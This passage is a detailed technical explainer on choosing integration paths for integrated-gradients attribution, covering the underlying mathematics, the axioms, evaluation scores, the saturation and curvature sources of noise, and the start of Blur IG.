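# Choosing the integration path in integrated gradients: blur, guided and adversarial variants

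## What a path method computes and how its results are scored

Integrated gradients explains a single prediction of a neural network. If an image classifier labels a photograph "goldfish", the method gives every pixel a number for its share in the goldfish score. Plotted in place of the pixels, the numbers form a heatmap, or saliency map. The method works on any input that a network can take gradients for, including text and molecules. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and used it to find a flaw in a chemistry network. Several atoms of one molecule had received identical scores although they had different neighbours. The architecture did not fully combine the features of single atoms with those of atom pairs, so it could not tell the atoms apart.

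Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a straight line through the space of possible inputs, for instance from a black image to the photograph. On photographs the resulting map is often noisy, partly because gradients on irrelevant pixels accumulate along the line. Researchers have since proposed many other paths between the same two kinds of end point, usually on the grounds that they produce a cleaner map. It is hard to tell whether a cleaner map is also a more accurate account of the network, because a real network rarely has a known correct answer to compare the map with.

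### From a gradient to a path integral

The network is a function $F$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ into one number, such as the probability of "goldfish". For an image, the features $x_i$ are the pixel intensities. An attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is feature $i$'s contribution to the output.

Contributions are measured against a baseline $x'$, an input that carries no information. When people blame an outcome on some cause, they compare it with what would have happened without that cause, and the baseline represents that absence. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for object recognition. They ask that the network's score at the baseline be close to zero and that the baseline contain no signal of its own. The first condition isn't enough because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its "elephant" score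 is zero, and attributions measured from that picture would partly reflect the microscope and the tampering. An image of pure noise meets both conditions about as well as a black one, so the starting point of the path is also a choice.

The gradient is a natural starting point for attribution. Its $i$-th entry, $\partial F/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model this rate is the feature's coefficient, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives the contribution exactly. In a deep network the rate holds only near the point where it is measured. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then saturates,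 staying at 1 for all larger $x$. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, and only $x$ could have caused the increase. Yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so an attribution based on the gradient there gives $x$ no credit.

The way out is to collect gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. A path is a smooth function $\gamma(\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1, that starts at the baseline, $\gamma(0) = x'$, and ends at the input, $\gamma(1) = x$. The attribution of feature $i$ along this path is

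$$a_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\; \gamma_i'(\alpha)\; d\alpha .$$

The integrand is the output's sensitivity to feature $i$ at the current point on the path, multiplied by how fast feature $i$ is changing there. A pixel whose value isn't changing gets no attribution at that point, however steep its gradient. Most of the later methods use this, since changing the path changes which pixels vary while the gradients are large.

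Integrated gradients is the case of the straight line, $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Every feature then moves at the constant speed $x_i - x_i'$, which comes out in front of the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

For the one-variable network above, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by the factor in front, which is 2, gives $x$ the full credit of 1. With a black baseline, the factor in front is zero for any pixel that is black in the photograph, so that pixel receives exactly zero credit even if the network depends on it heavily.

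In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. It computes the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced images along the line, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by $x_i - x_i'$. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral, but a translation model needed 100 to 1,000 because it was more strongly nonlinear.

The general formula does not require a straight line. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, start from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and sharpen it, whereas the straight-line path starts from a black image and brightens it. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, let the path depend on the network $F$. They define an adaptive path as a function $\gamma^F$ with the same two end points and put it into the same integral.

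### The same total along every path

All of these methods have a property in common, completeness: the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The proof takes two steps. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\, \gamma_i'(\alpha).$$

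This is the directional derivative, the rate of change of $F$ along the path. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $F(\gamma(1)) - F(\gamma(0)) = F(x) - F(x')$ on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the sum of the $n$ attributions on the right. The sum therefore depends only on the path's endpoints. The same argument holds for an adaptive path, because the path is fixed once the algorithm has found it.

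Users can also easily check the arithmetic using completeness. If the attributions do not add up to the difference in outputs, the sum has too few steps.

The proof has a gap, which *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) closes. Networks contain ReLUs and max-pooling (an operation that keeps only the largest of several values), which have no derivative at some points. The 2017 paper assumed that $F$ is continuous, and differentiable almost everywhere. That is too weak, as Cantor's staircase, a standard counterexample in analysis, shows. It climbs continuously from 0 to 1 but has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0. Lerma and Lucas instead assume that $F$ is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output never changes faster than some fixed multiple of the distance moved, and that $F$ is differentiable at almost every point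 of the path. Common networks satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but the condition on the path can fail. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ lies on that line.

The total attribution is the same for every path, but how it divides among the features can depend on the path, as an example with two features shows. Let $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The output rises from 0 to 1, and both features must increase for it to rise. The partial derivatives are $\partial F/\partial x_1 = x_2$ and $\partial F/\partial x_2 = x_1$.

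On the straight line both features equal $\alpha$ throughout, so each receives $\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 1/2$. If $x_1$ instead moves from 0 to 1 first, while $x_2$ stays at 0, the output's sensitivity to $x_1$ is $x_2 = 0$, so $x_1$ receives 0. Then $x_2$ moves from 0 to 1 while $x_1$ stays at 1, so the output's sensitivity to $x_2$ is 1 throughout and $x_2$ receives 1. If $x_2$ moves first, the two attributions are swapped.

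| Path from (0,0) to (1,1) | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Along the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| $x_2$ up to 2, then $x_1$ to 1, then $x_2$ back down to 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Lerma and Lucas illustrate this by drawing the path in the unit square, where the attribution of $x_1$ is the area under the path and that of $x_2$ is the area above it. The two areas fill the square, so the attributions always sum to 1. Bending the path can produce any split between $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. A path that overshoots and comes back, as in the last row of the table, can give a feature negative attribution for an output that it helped to raise.

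Changing the baseline also changes the split. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) keep the straight line in this example but start it from $(1,0)$. The result is $(0,1)$, because only $x_2$ changes along this path. They consider both answers correct, since each is for a different comparison. That is reasonable, but it means that completeness, although authors advertise it, gives no reason to prefer one path over another.

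### Properties beyond completeness

Authors of new path methods usually list the formal properties that their method keeps. Besides completeness, these are:

- *Sensitivity.* If input and baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient failed this test on the one-variable network. Completeness guarantees it, because the one changed feature has to account for the whole difference.
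- *Sensitivity to dummy features*, or the dummy property. A feature that the function does not depend on receives zero. Along any path its partial derivative is zero everywhere, so there is nothing to add up.
- *Implementation invariance.* Two networks that give the same output for every input receive the same attributions, whatever their internal wiring.
- *Linearity.* If a model is a weighted sum of two others, $aF_1 + bF_2$, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. The integral delivers this as long as one path serves all three models, which a path that depends on the model need not do.
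- *Symmetry.* Suppose that swapping two features never changes the output, and that the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Then they receive equal attributions.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two well-known methods, lack implementation invariance, so they can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Both pass the output score back through the network layer by layer, using rules that differ from the ordinary chain rule. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that such attributions may carry information about the architecture that is unrelated to the function.

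Sundararajan and colleagues use a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 about cost sharing, the economic problem of dividing the bill for a joint project among participants with different demands. As they state it, path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy property and implementation invariance. Xu and colleagues replace the fourth condition with affine scale invariance, which means that changing the units or zero point of a feature must not change its attribution. Both versions support integrating along a path but don't determine which path to use.

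The 2017 paper uses symmetry to justify the straight line, but it overstates the case by claiming that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas prove a more careful version for paths on which each feature moves steadily in one direction. If two features start at equal values and end at equal values, such a path gives them equal credit for every symmetric function if and only if it keeps them equal all the way along. If the features start or end at different values, symmetry doesn't constrain the path, so it may bend. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that does this by adding a curve to the straight line. The curve's size is proportional to $(p_1 - p_2)^2 + (q_1 - q_2)^2$, where $p$ is the baseline and $q$ the input, so the added term is zero exactly when symmetry applies. They acknowledge that the example is artificial, and they see no reason to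 leave the straight line without some positive justification.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 paper that averages over several paths can satisfy the same properties. The Shapley–Shubik method, also from economics, switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over all possible orders. It agrees with the straight line for $x_1 x_2$, but not for $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. In that case the straight line gives everything to $x_1$, which is the smaller of the two at every point on the way, while the average over both orders gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection to averaging is stronger, since an image of 100 by 100 pixels has $10{,}000!$ orders, and each order takes 10,000 calls to the network.

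The symmetry property rarely applies to photographs, because swapping two pixels will generally change a classifier's output. Xu and colleagues also object that the property ignores where two features sit in the image, and seems to make sense only for inputs without geometry, such as text. They instead justify their own path by requirements on the sequence of images. Anyone who proposes a path for images therefore has to argue from something other than the properties above, and the papers on this subject rely largely on test results.

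### Scoring a map without a known answer

Sundararajan and colleagues did not trust such tests. They argued that a bad score could come from the attribution method, from a network that behaves oddly, or from the unnatural images the test creates. They could think of no experiment that would separate the three, so they turned to formal properties. In their review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put the lack of ground truth first among the field's open problems. They add that human annotation does not supply it, because nobody knows whether the network works the way the annotators do. They distinguish how well an explanation makes sense to people from its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the network uses. Common scores differ in which of these they measure.

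Localisation scores compare the map with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. The crudest is the pointing game, which counts a hit if the map's highest pixel lies inside the box. The localisation AUC (area under the curve) uses all the pixels. It treats each pixel's attribution as a guess that the pixel belongs to the object, lowers the threshold for a "yes" step by step, and plots the share of object pixels found against the share of background pixels wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 when every object pixel has a higher attribution than every background pixel, and about 0.5 for a random map. (Wang and colleagues describe a different area score, built on the pointing game, which tracks whether the region that holds the top $p$ per cent of all attribution stays within the box as $p$ grows.) Maps that concentrate on the object score highly, but this measures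 agreement with the person who marked the object, not necessarily with the network. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the classifier partly relies on the road to recognise the car, a map that correctly shows the road gets a lower score.

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores that leave people out. For the deletion score, rank the pixels by attribution, remove them from the highest down, and record the network's probability for the predicted class after each step. With $L$ steps, and $x^{(k)}$ for the image after step $k$, the score is in essence the average

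$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} F\big(x^{(k)}\big),$$

that is, the area under the probability curve. Low is good: the map has put first the pixels without which the prediction collapses. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) offers a plain reading of a deletion score of 0.27 for a picture of an albatross, namely that about 27% of the pixels have to go before the network completely forgets the bird. (The reading is exact if the probability drops from 1 to 0 in a single step.)

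The insertion score starts from an image with the pixels removed, adds them back from the highest-ranked down, and takes the area under the rising prediction curve. A high score is good because it means that a few top-ranked pixels are enough to restore the prediction. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that inserting the $k$ most important of $d$ pixels leaves the same picture as deleting the $d-k$ least important, so an insertion score is also a deletion score with the order reversed. This holds only when both tests replace missing pixels with the same thing, which Petsiuk and colleagues chose not to do. For deletion, they paint removed pixels a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred patches from their surroundings. For insertion, they start with a blurred copy of the photograph, because the classifier may label an oval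 region on a plain canvas a balloon.

DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score. It is high only when adding the top-ranked pixels quickly restores the prediction and removing them quickly destroys it.

All three numbers depend only on how the attributions rank the pixels. In the example $F = x_1 x_2$, every row of the table above therefore gets the same scores, because the output is 0 whether either feature is removed or either is restored alone. Such a test can distinguish two paths only when they rank the features differently and the difference changes the output.

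The Softmax Information Curve (SIC) is a variant of insertion. It also starts from a blurred image, restores the top-ranked pixels first, and plots the network's softmax probability for the original prediction on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis shows how much information the partly restored image contains, estimated from its compressed file size, instead of the number of pixels restored. A larger area under the curve is better because it means the map recovers the prediction from less image content. The Accuracy Information Curve plots average accuracy instead of softmax probability.

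All of these tests run the network on altered images unlike any in its training data, and its confidence may fall for that reason alone. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) addresses this by replacing the top-ranked pixels in both the training and test images, training a new network on the altered training images, and measuring how far test accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on images with pixels replaced, a large fall suggests that those pixels held information needed for the task, and the attribution method that picked them scores well. ROAR requires a full round of training for every method and every fraction of pixels removed.

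Retraining introduces another problem, because the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If a method cuts out the outline of a bird, the new network can learn to recognise birds by the outline of the hole. ROAD ("remove and debias"), a successor to ROAR, is designed to prevent this. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the shape of the removed region hard to detect, and it tests the original network without retraining. When the highest-ranked pixels are removed first, a good map again makes accuracy fall fast.

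## How the straight line accumulates noise

At each step along the straight line, every pixel receives a share of the change in the network's output. The map becomes noisy when pixels accumulate large positive and negative shares while the output hardly changes. Checking completeness does not reveal this noise, because the positive and negative shares cancel in the total.

Where the directional derivative is zero, the pixels' shares add up to zero, but one pixel can still receive +5 and another −5. The gradient is then perpendicular to the line, so the output would change if the image moved sideways off the line, which it never does.

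Researchers have explained such shares in two ways. One explanation is saturation, in which the output levels off early and the integral still includes gradients from the flat remainder of the line. The other is curvature, in which the output bends so sharply around the line that the gradient is large but nearly perpendicular to it. This can happen whether the output along the line is flat or rising.

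The two accounts overlap, since a flat stretch adds noise only if the gradient there is nonzero and perpendicular to the line. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives an example where the gradient is zero, a single ReLU whose input stays negative along the whole line. Integrated gradients then gives every feature zero, which is too little credit rather than misplaced credit. Sarpong and Commey call this failure "saturation", whereas the measurements below concern an output that is flat along the line but has a nonzero gradient.

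### Gradients from the flat part of the line

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) made the saturation argument in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, before the name "axiomatic attribution" existed. They brightened thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, from black and recorded the score that a GoogLeNet classifier gave to its top class. The score levelled off for all thirty, and for most of them by about a fifth of the way to full brightness. The activations before the final softmax, which turns raw class scores (logits) into probabilities, levelled off too. For a photograph of a camera, the gradients were large at low brightness and almost zero later, so they interpreted the early gradients as driving the prediction. They integrated along the whole line to capture those gradients.

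Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, checked whether the early gradients really dominate the integral. They cut the line at the first point $\alpha^*$ where the output has completed a chosen fraction $\psi$ of its total rise, and computed the two parts separately:

$$\mathrm{Left}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^{\alpha^*} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha, \qquad \mathrm{Right}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_{\alpha^*}^{1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

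The two parts sum to ordinary integrated gradients. By completeness, the left attributions sum to a fraction $\psi$ of the total change in output, and the right attributions sum to the remaining $1-\psi$. With $\psi = 0.9$, the right part accounts for a tenth of the change. Miglani and colleagues applied this split to 2,500 ImageNet validation images and three networks, using a baseline of zero, 200 steps, and the logit of the labelled class as $F$.

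| Average at $\psi = 0.9$ | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut point $\alpha^*$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of right part ÷ size of left part | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Cosine similarity, left and right | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity, left and full | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, right and full | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The right part of the line accounts for only a tenth of the output change, but its attributions are around twice as large as the left part's, measured by the $L_2$ norm (the square root of the summed squares). The right part also largely determines the final map, since the full attributions resemble it more than they resemble the left part in all three networks, and the two parts don't much resemble each other. With a stricter cut, at $\psi = 0.99$, the right-to-left ratios fall to 1.57, 1.05 and 0.76, so the right part is the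 smaller one for VGG-19.

Miglani and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the flat stretch usually being longer than the stretch where the logit rises. The gradient spikes during the rise and is smaller afterwards, but it stays well above zero. This explanation fits Inception-v3 better than VGG-19, where the two stretches are about equally long on average and the right part is still 1.7 times as large. A few images with very early cut points could be inflating that average. The "flat" stretch can also contain dips and overshoots, because the cut marks only the first time the output passes 90% of its rise.

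The flat stretch, on the right part of the path, contributes a lot to the attributions but is less informative than the rest. Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in order of attribution, once with the highest first and once with the lowest first, and measured the area between the two output curves. An area of zero means that the order makes no difference. On Inception-v3 the left part scored 0.284, the full map 0.249 and the right part 0.157, and the ranking was the same on the other two networks. The left part was also more stable under small random changes to the image. On Inception-v3, the largest change in the attributions averaged 53% of their own size for the left part and 67% for the right.

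These results support dropping the flat stretch, or giving its steps less weight as several later methods do. However, the pixel test may be biased towards this conclusion, because it replaces removed pixels with zero, the same value as the baseline, and the left part of the path consists of images close to that baseline.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows large gradients accumulating at small $\alpha$. This can be consistent with the findings above, because a short spike can be higher than a long tail and still contribute less in total. The paper's plot of the running total also sums over all pixels, so it would level off even if individual pixels kept accumulating large attributions of opposite sign.

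Part of the difference from the 2016 result probably comes from the choice of output. Using the softmax probability $S$ of the class multiplies the gradient of its logit by $S(1-S)$ and adds terms for the other classes. This factor is about 0.006 at the camera's score of 0.994, compared with 0.25 at a probability of one half, so a confident prediction reduces the gradients where the output is flat. If the probability instead levels off near one half, the factor is largest where the output has stopped changing. Miglani and colleagues therefore warn that the softmax does not always solve the problem, and they advise users to plot the output and the gradients along the line before trusting the map.

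### Large gradients across the line

To find the source of the gradients on the flat stretch, the Guided IG paper examines the direction of the gradient. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the norm of the gradient with the directional derivative along the line from black to a photograph, and found that the norm was larger by an order of magnitude. In their plotted example, the directional derivative is close to zero from about $\alpha = 0.3$ onward, while the gradient stays large to the end.

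A nearly perpendicular gradient is not surprising in itself. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, and a randomly oriented vector in that many dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/390 with any fixed direction. But random gradients would add little noise, because they would point in a different direction at each step and average out.

Kapishnikov and colleagues report that they do not average out. For a photograph of a house finch, they took the gradients at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.5 and 0.9 and computed the cosine similarity of each with the gradients at all the other steps. The gradients tended to correlate, so a pixel that receives undeserved credit at one step is likely to receive more of it at the next. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the unwanted part of a pixel's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ at every step, and any two steps have correlation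 $\rho$, then the average over $m$ steps has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

Averaging over 200 steps shrinks the typical error to 7% of its size at a single step if the errors at different steps are uncorrelated, but only to 45% if their correlation is 0.2. In the correlated case, adding more steps hardly helps.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) instead models the noise as zero-mean and uncorrelated from step to step. On that assumption, it derives a weighting that reduces the noise, mainly by damping the gradients near the baseline. This is nearly the opposite of what Miglani and colleagues found in their experiments, where gradients nearer the baseline were more faithful. The evidence for correlation is also thin. The published plots of the gradient norm and of the correlations each show a single photograph, and the Guided IG paper offers no evidence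 of correlation on the scale of the saturation study, which used 2,500 images.

*IG2* (2024) cites both studies for a single definition of "saturation effects", but sideways gradients can spoil a map when nothing is saturated. The following example with two features is this reference's own calculation. Let

$$F(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 3(x_1-x_2)\,e^{-100(x_1-x_2)^2}\cdot 4t(1-t), \qquad t=\frac{x_1+x_2}{2},$$

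with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The first term is a plain dependence on $x_1$. The second makes a low ridge on one side of the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$ and a shallow trench on the other. It is zero on the diagonal itself, never exceeds 0.13 in size within the unit square, and has practically vanished once the two features differ by 0.3. Almost everywhere, then, $F$ is just $x_1$.

The straight line runs along the diagonal, on the steep slope between trench and ridge. The partial derivatives there are

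$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1} = 1 + 12\alpha(1-\alpha), \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2} = -12\alpha(1-\alpha).$$

Along the line, the two partial derivatives always add up to 1, so the output climbs steadily from start to finish. Halfway along, the gradient is $(4,-3)$. Its length is 5, but the slope in the direction of the line is only 0.71 per unit of distance, so the gradient is at 82 degrees to the line. Since $12\alpha(1-\alpha)$ integrates to 2, the attributions are $(3,-2)$. The second feature receives −2 even though changing it alone, anywhere in the square, never moves the output by more than about 0.26.

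Moving one feature at a time avoids the slope. If $x_1$ moves first, its attribution is $F(1,0) - F(0,0) = 1 + 3e^{-100}$, which is practically 1, and the attribution of $x_2$ is practically 0. Moving $x_2$ first also gives about $(1,0)$. All three pairs of attributions sum to 1.

The example was built to disfavour the straight line, but it is just as easy to build one that favours it. Replace the second term with a bump of height 3 at the corner $(1,0)$, so that $F = x_1 + 3e^{-100((x_1-1)^2 + x_2^2)}$. The straight line passes too far from the bump to be affected by it and gives attributions of $(1,0)$. The path that moves $x_1$ first crosses the bump's peak and gives $(4,-3)$. Which path is cleaner depends on where the network is steep, so only measurements on real networks can show which is better in practice.

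### Numerical error, the baseline and the network's geometry

Some of the noise could come from approximating the integral with a finite sum. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to measure this error. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so any line through its input space splits into segments on which the gradient is constant. Their algorithm finds every segment, then computes integrated gradients exactly by multiplying each feature's gradient by its change along the segment and adding up the results.

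They applied it to three small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. For comparison, they computed the usual sum with enough steps for the attributions to add up approximately to the change in output. Its average error against the exact values was 25%, 24% and 45% for the three networks. Attributions can therefore pass the completeness check and still be inaccurate, since errors on different pixels can cancel in the total. More steps reduce the error. The usual sum came within 5% of the exact values after 137 to 269 steps on average, excluding images that needed more than 1,000, and the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, needed 92 to 223.

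Miglani et al. and Kapishnikov et al. both used 200 steps on much larger networks, where the line probably crosses many more segments, so some of the noise they saw may be numerical. But noise can also arise without numerical error, since the $(3,-2)$ in the ridge example is the exact integral. Curvature also affects the numerical error. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) shows that replacing ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it, makes the sum converge in fewer steps.

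The baseline may also contribute to the noise. Sturmfels and colleagues compared black, blurred, random and other baselines, as well as averages over many baselines, and the maps differed visibly. In their pixel-removal tests on 1,000 images, baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise beat most of the others, but they declined to name a best one. The blurred baseline did particularly well when the test removed pixels by blurring, which suggests that scores depend partly on how closely the baseline matches the removal method.

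Results in the Guided IG paper allow a rough comparison of the effects of baseline and path. On Open Images, a large photograph collection, integrated gradients from a black baseline had a localisation AUC of 0.557, and Guided IG, which moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first, had 0.630. When both methods were averaged over two random baselines instead, they scored 0.600 and 0.607, so changing the baseline removed most of Guided IG's advantage. On ImageNet with an Inception network, the change removed less of it, narrowing the gap from 0.057 to 0.033. Averaging over two baselines also averages over two lines, which may itself smooth the map. Even so, someone who compares paths only from a black baseline could credit the path with an improvement that a better baseline would also have produced.

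*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) instead attributes the noise to the intermediate images. The straight line scales the whole difference between the baseline and the photograph by one number, so fine detail appears at the same rate as large shapes. The paper argues that this fine detail triggers erratic gradients before the main structure is in place.

The remaining candidate is the shape of the network's output. The central work on this is *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* by Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019). They altered photographs almost invisibly so that the network's output stayed nearly the same but the explanation became a map they had chosen. For instance, a picture of a dog was given the explanation for a picture of a cat. This worked for six explanation methods, including integrated gradients, with 100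 ImageNet images for each method on a VGG-16 network.

Their account starts from the surface of all images that receive the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so if a small step along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must be strongly curved. For networks with softplus in place of ReLU, and as long as the gradient does not vanish nearby, they prove that

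$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\, d(p,p_0).$$

Here $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $p$ and $p_0$ are two images on the surface, $d$ is the shortest distance between them along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's strongest curvature in the neighbourhood. $\beta$ sets how sharply the softplus bends, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound becomes too loose to be useful. Lowering $\beta$ to around 1 when computing the explanation made the maps smoother and much harder to manipulate.

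The theorem covers the plain gradient, not the integral along a line. The manipulated images also came from a deliberate search, which took a few thousand rounds of optimisation per image, so they do not show how often an ordinary straight line passes through such places. Dombrowski and colleagues do establish that these places exist close to ordinary photographs, and Kapishnikov and colleagues interpret their own measurements as consistent with this. The geometry is then better seen as an explanation for the perpendicular gradients than as a competing account.

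The geometry may be so rough because training does little to constrain the network's gradients. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem that a function defined on a curved surface inside a larger space can be extended to the whole space with any slopes at right angles to the surface. If realistic images form such a surface, good performance on them leaves those slopes open. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that standard training objectives do not restrain input gradients, which come to resemble white noise as networks get deeper. A photograph at 30% brightness is not quite a realistic image, so the argument plausibly applies to much of the line. However, it concerns slopes at right angles to the set of realistic images, and those need not be at right angles to the line.

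### Whether the noise is real sensitivity

All of this assumes that the scattered attributions are errors, but they might be accurate if the network does react to scattered background pixels. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, trace this suggestion to the 2017 paper that introduced SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. They complain that researchers had built many methods on the view that the attributions are errors without verifying it.

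To test the suggestion, Kim and colleagues covered the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a patch of random pixel values and trained a network on these images. The patch carried no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed. Plain gradients were still non-zero on the patch, and integrated gradients gave it a non-trivial amount of attribution even after a threshold removed the weaker scores. They conclude that such maps can be misleading, but acknowledge that some noise may fall on relevant features.

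The experiment shows that the patch is useless for the task, but the network may still respond to it. Training does not force a network to have zero slope on useless pixels, and if changing the patch changes the output, a map that highlights the patch describes the network accurately. A more direct check is to change the suspicious pixels and watch the output. Sundararajan and colleagues did this in 2016 for the camera photograph, where most pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those regions raised the camera score from 0.994 to 0.997, so the prediction for that image did not need most of the pixels with large gradients.

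*Saliency strikes back* (2023) offers broader evidence of the same kind. It filters the fine-grained component out of gradients and measures how well a linear approximation based on the remainder predicts the network's output. The filtered gradients gave nearly the same error as the unfiltered ones, while gradients set to zero did much worse. Most of the speckle apparently contributes little to describing the network's local response.

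Even so, the gradients are correct as derivatives. Kapishnikov and colleagues point out that close to any point on the line there are images with very high scores and images with very low ones, which make the gradient large. In the ridge example, too, $(3,-2)$ correctly gives the slopes along the diagonal. The disagreement is over whether steepness towards images off the path should count in explaining this prediction. Someone who wants to know how the network could be fooled would want to see it, but someone asking which parts of the photograph led to "house finch" probably would not.

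Treating everything from the flat stretch as noise would go too far. In the pixel-removal test by Miglani and colleagues, a ranking unrelated to the network's behaviour should score about zero. The right part scored 0.157, 0.088 and 0.081 on the three networks, a little over half the left part's scores.

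## Coarse-to-fine paths: blur and singular-value ordering

A coarse-to-fine path adds the large structures of a photograph first and the fine ones later, whereas the straight line adds both at the same rate. The gradients for fine detail then come from images that already contain the object's overall shape. Blur IG does this by sharpening a blurred copy of the photograph. Spectral IG, a 2026 method, splits the photograph into components and adds the strongest ones first.

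### Sharpening a blurred photograph

Xu and colleagues designed Blur IG for images and sound, where a single pixel or instant tells a network almost nothing and the information lies in edges, textures and frequencies. Write $z(x,y)$ for the brightness of the photograph at pixel $(x,y)$. Each image on the path replaces every pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights from a two-dimensional bell curve, the Gaussian kernel:

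$$L(x,y,\alpha) = \sum_{m}\sum_{n} \frac{1}{\pi\alpha}\, e^{-(m^2+n^2)/\alpha}\; z(x-m,\,y-n).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the amount of blur. It decreases from a large value $\alpha_{\max}$ to 0, where $L$ is the original photograph. On other paths, $\alpha$ instead measures progress from 0 to 1.

Xu and colleagues call $\alpha$ the variance of the kernel, which can mislead because $\alpha$ is twice the variance along each axis. *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (Lindeberg, 2023) uses the usual form of the Gaussian, with $e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2s}$, where $s=\sigma^2$ is the variance along each axis. Matching the exponents gives $\alpha = 2\sigma^2$, so a blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 4$ pixels has $\alpha = 32$.

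The attribution of a pixel is the path integral with these images put in:

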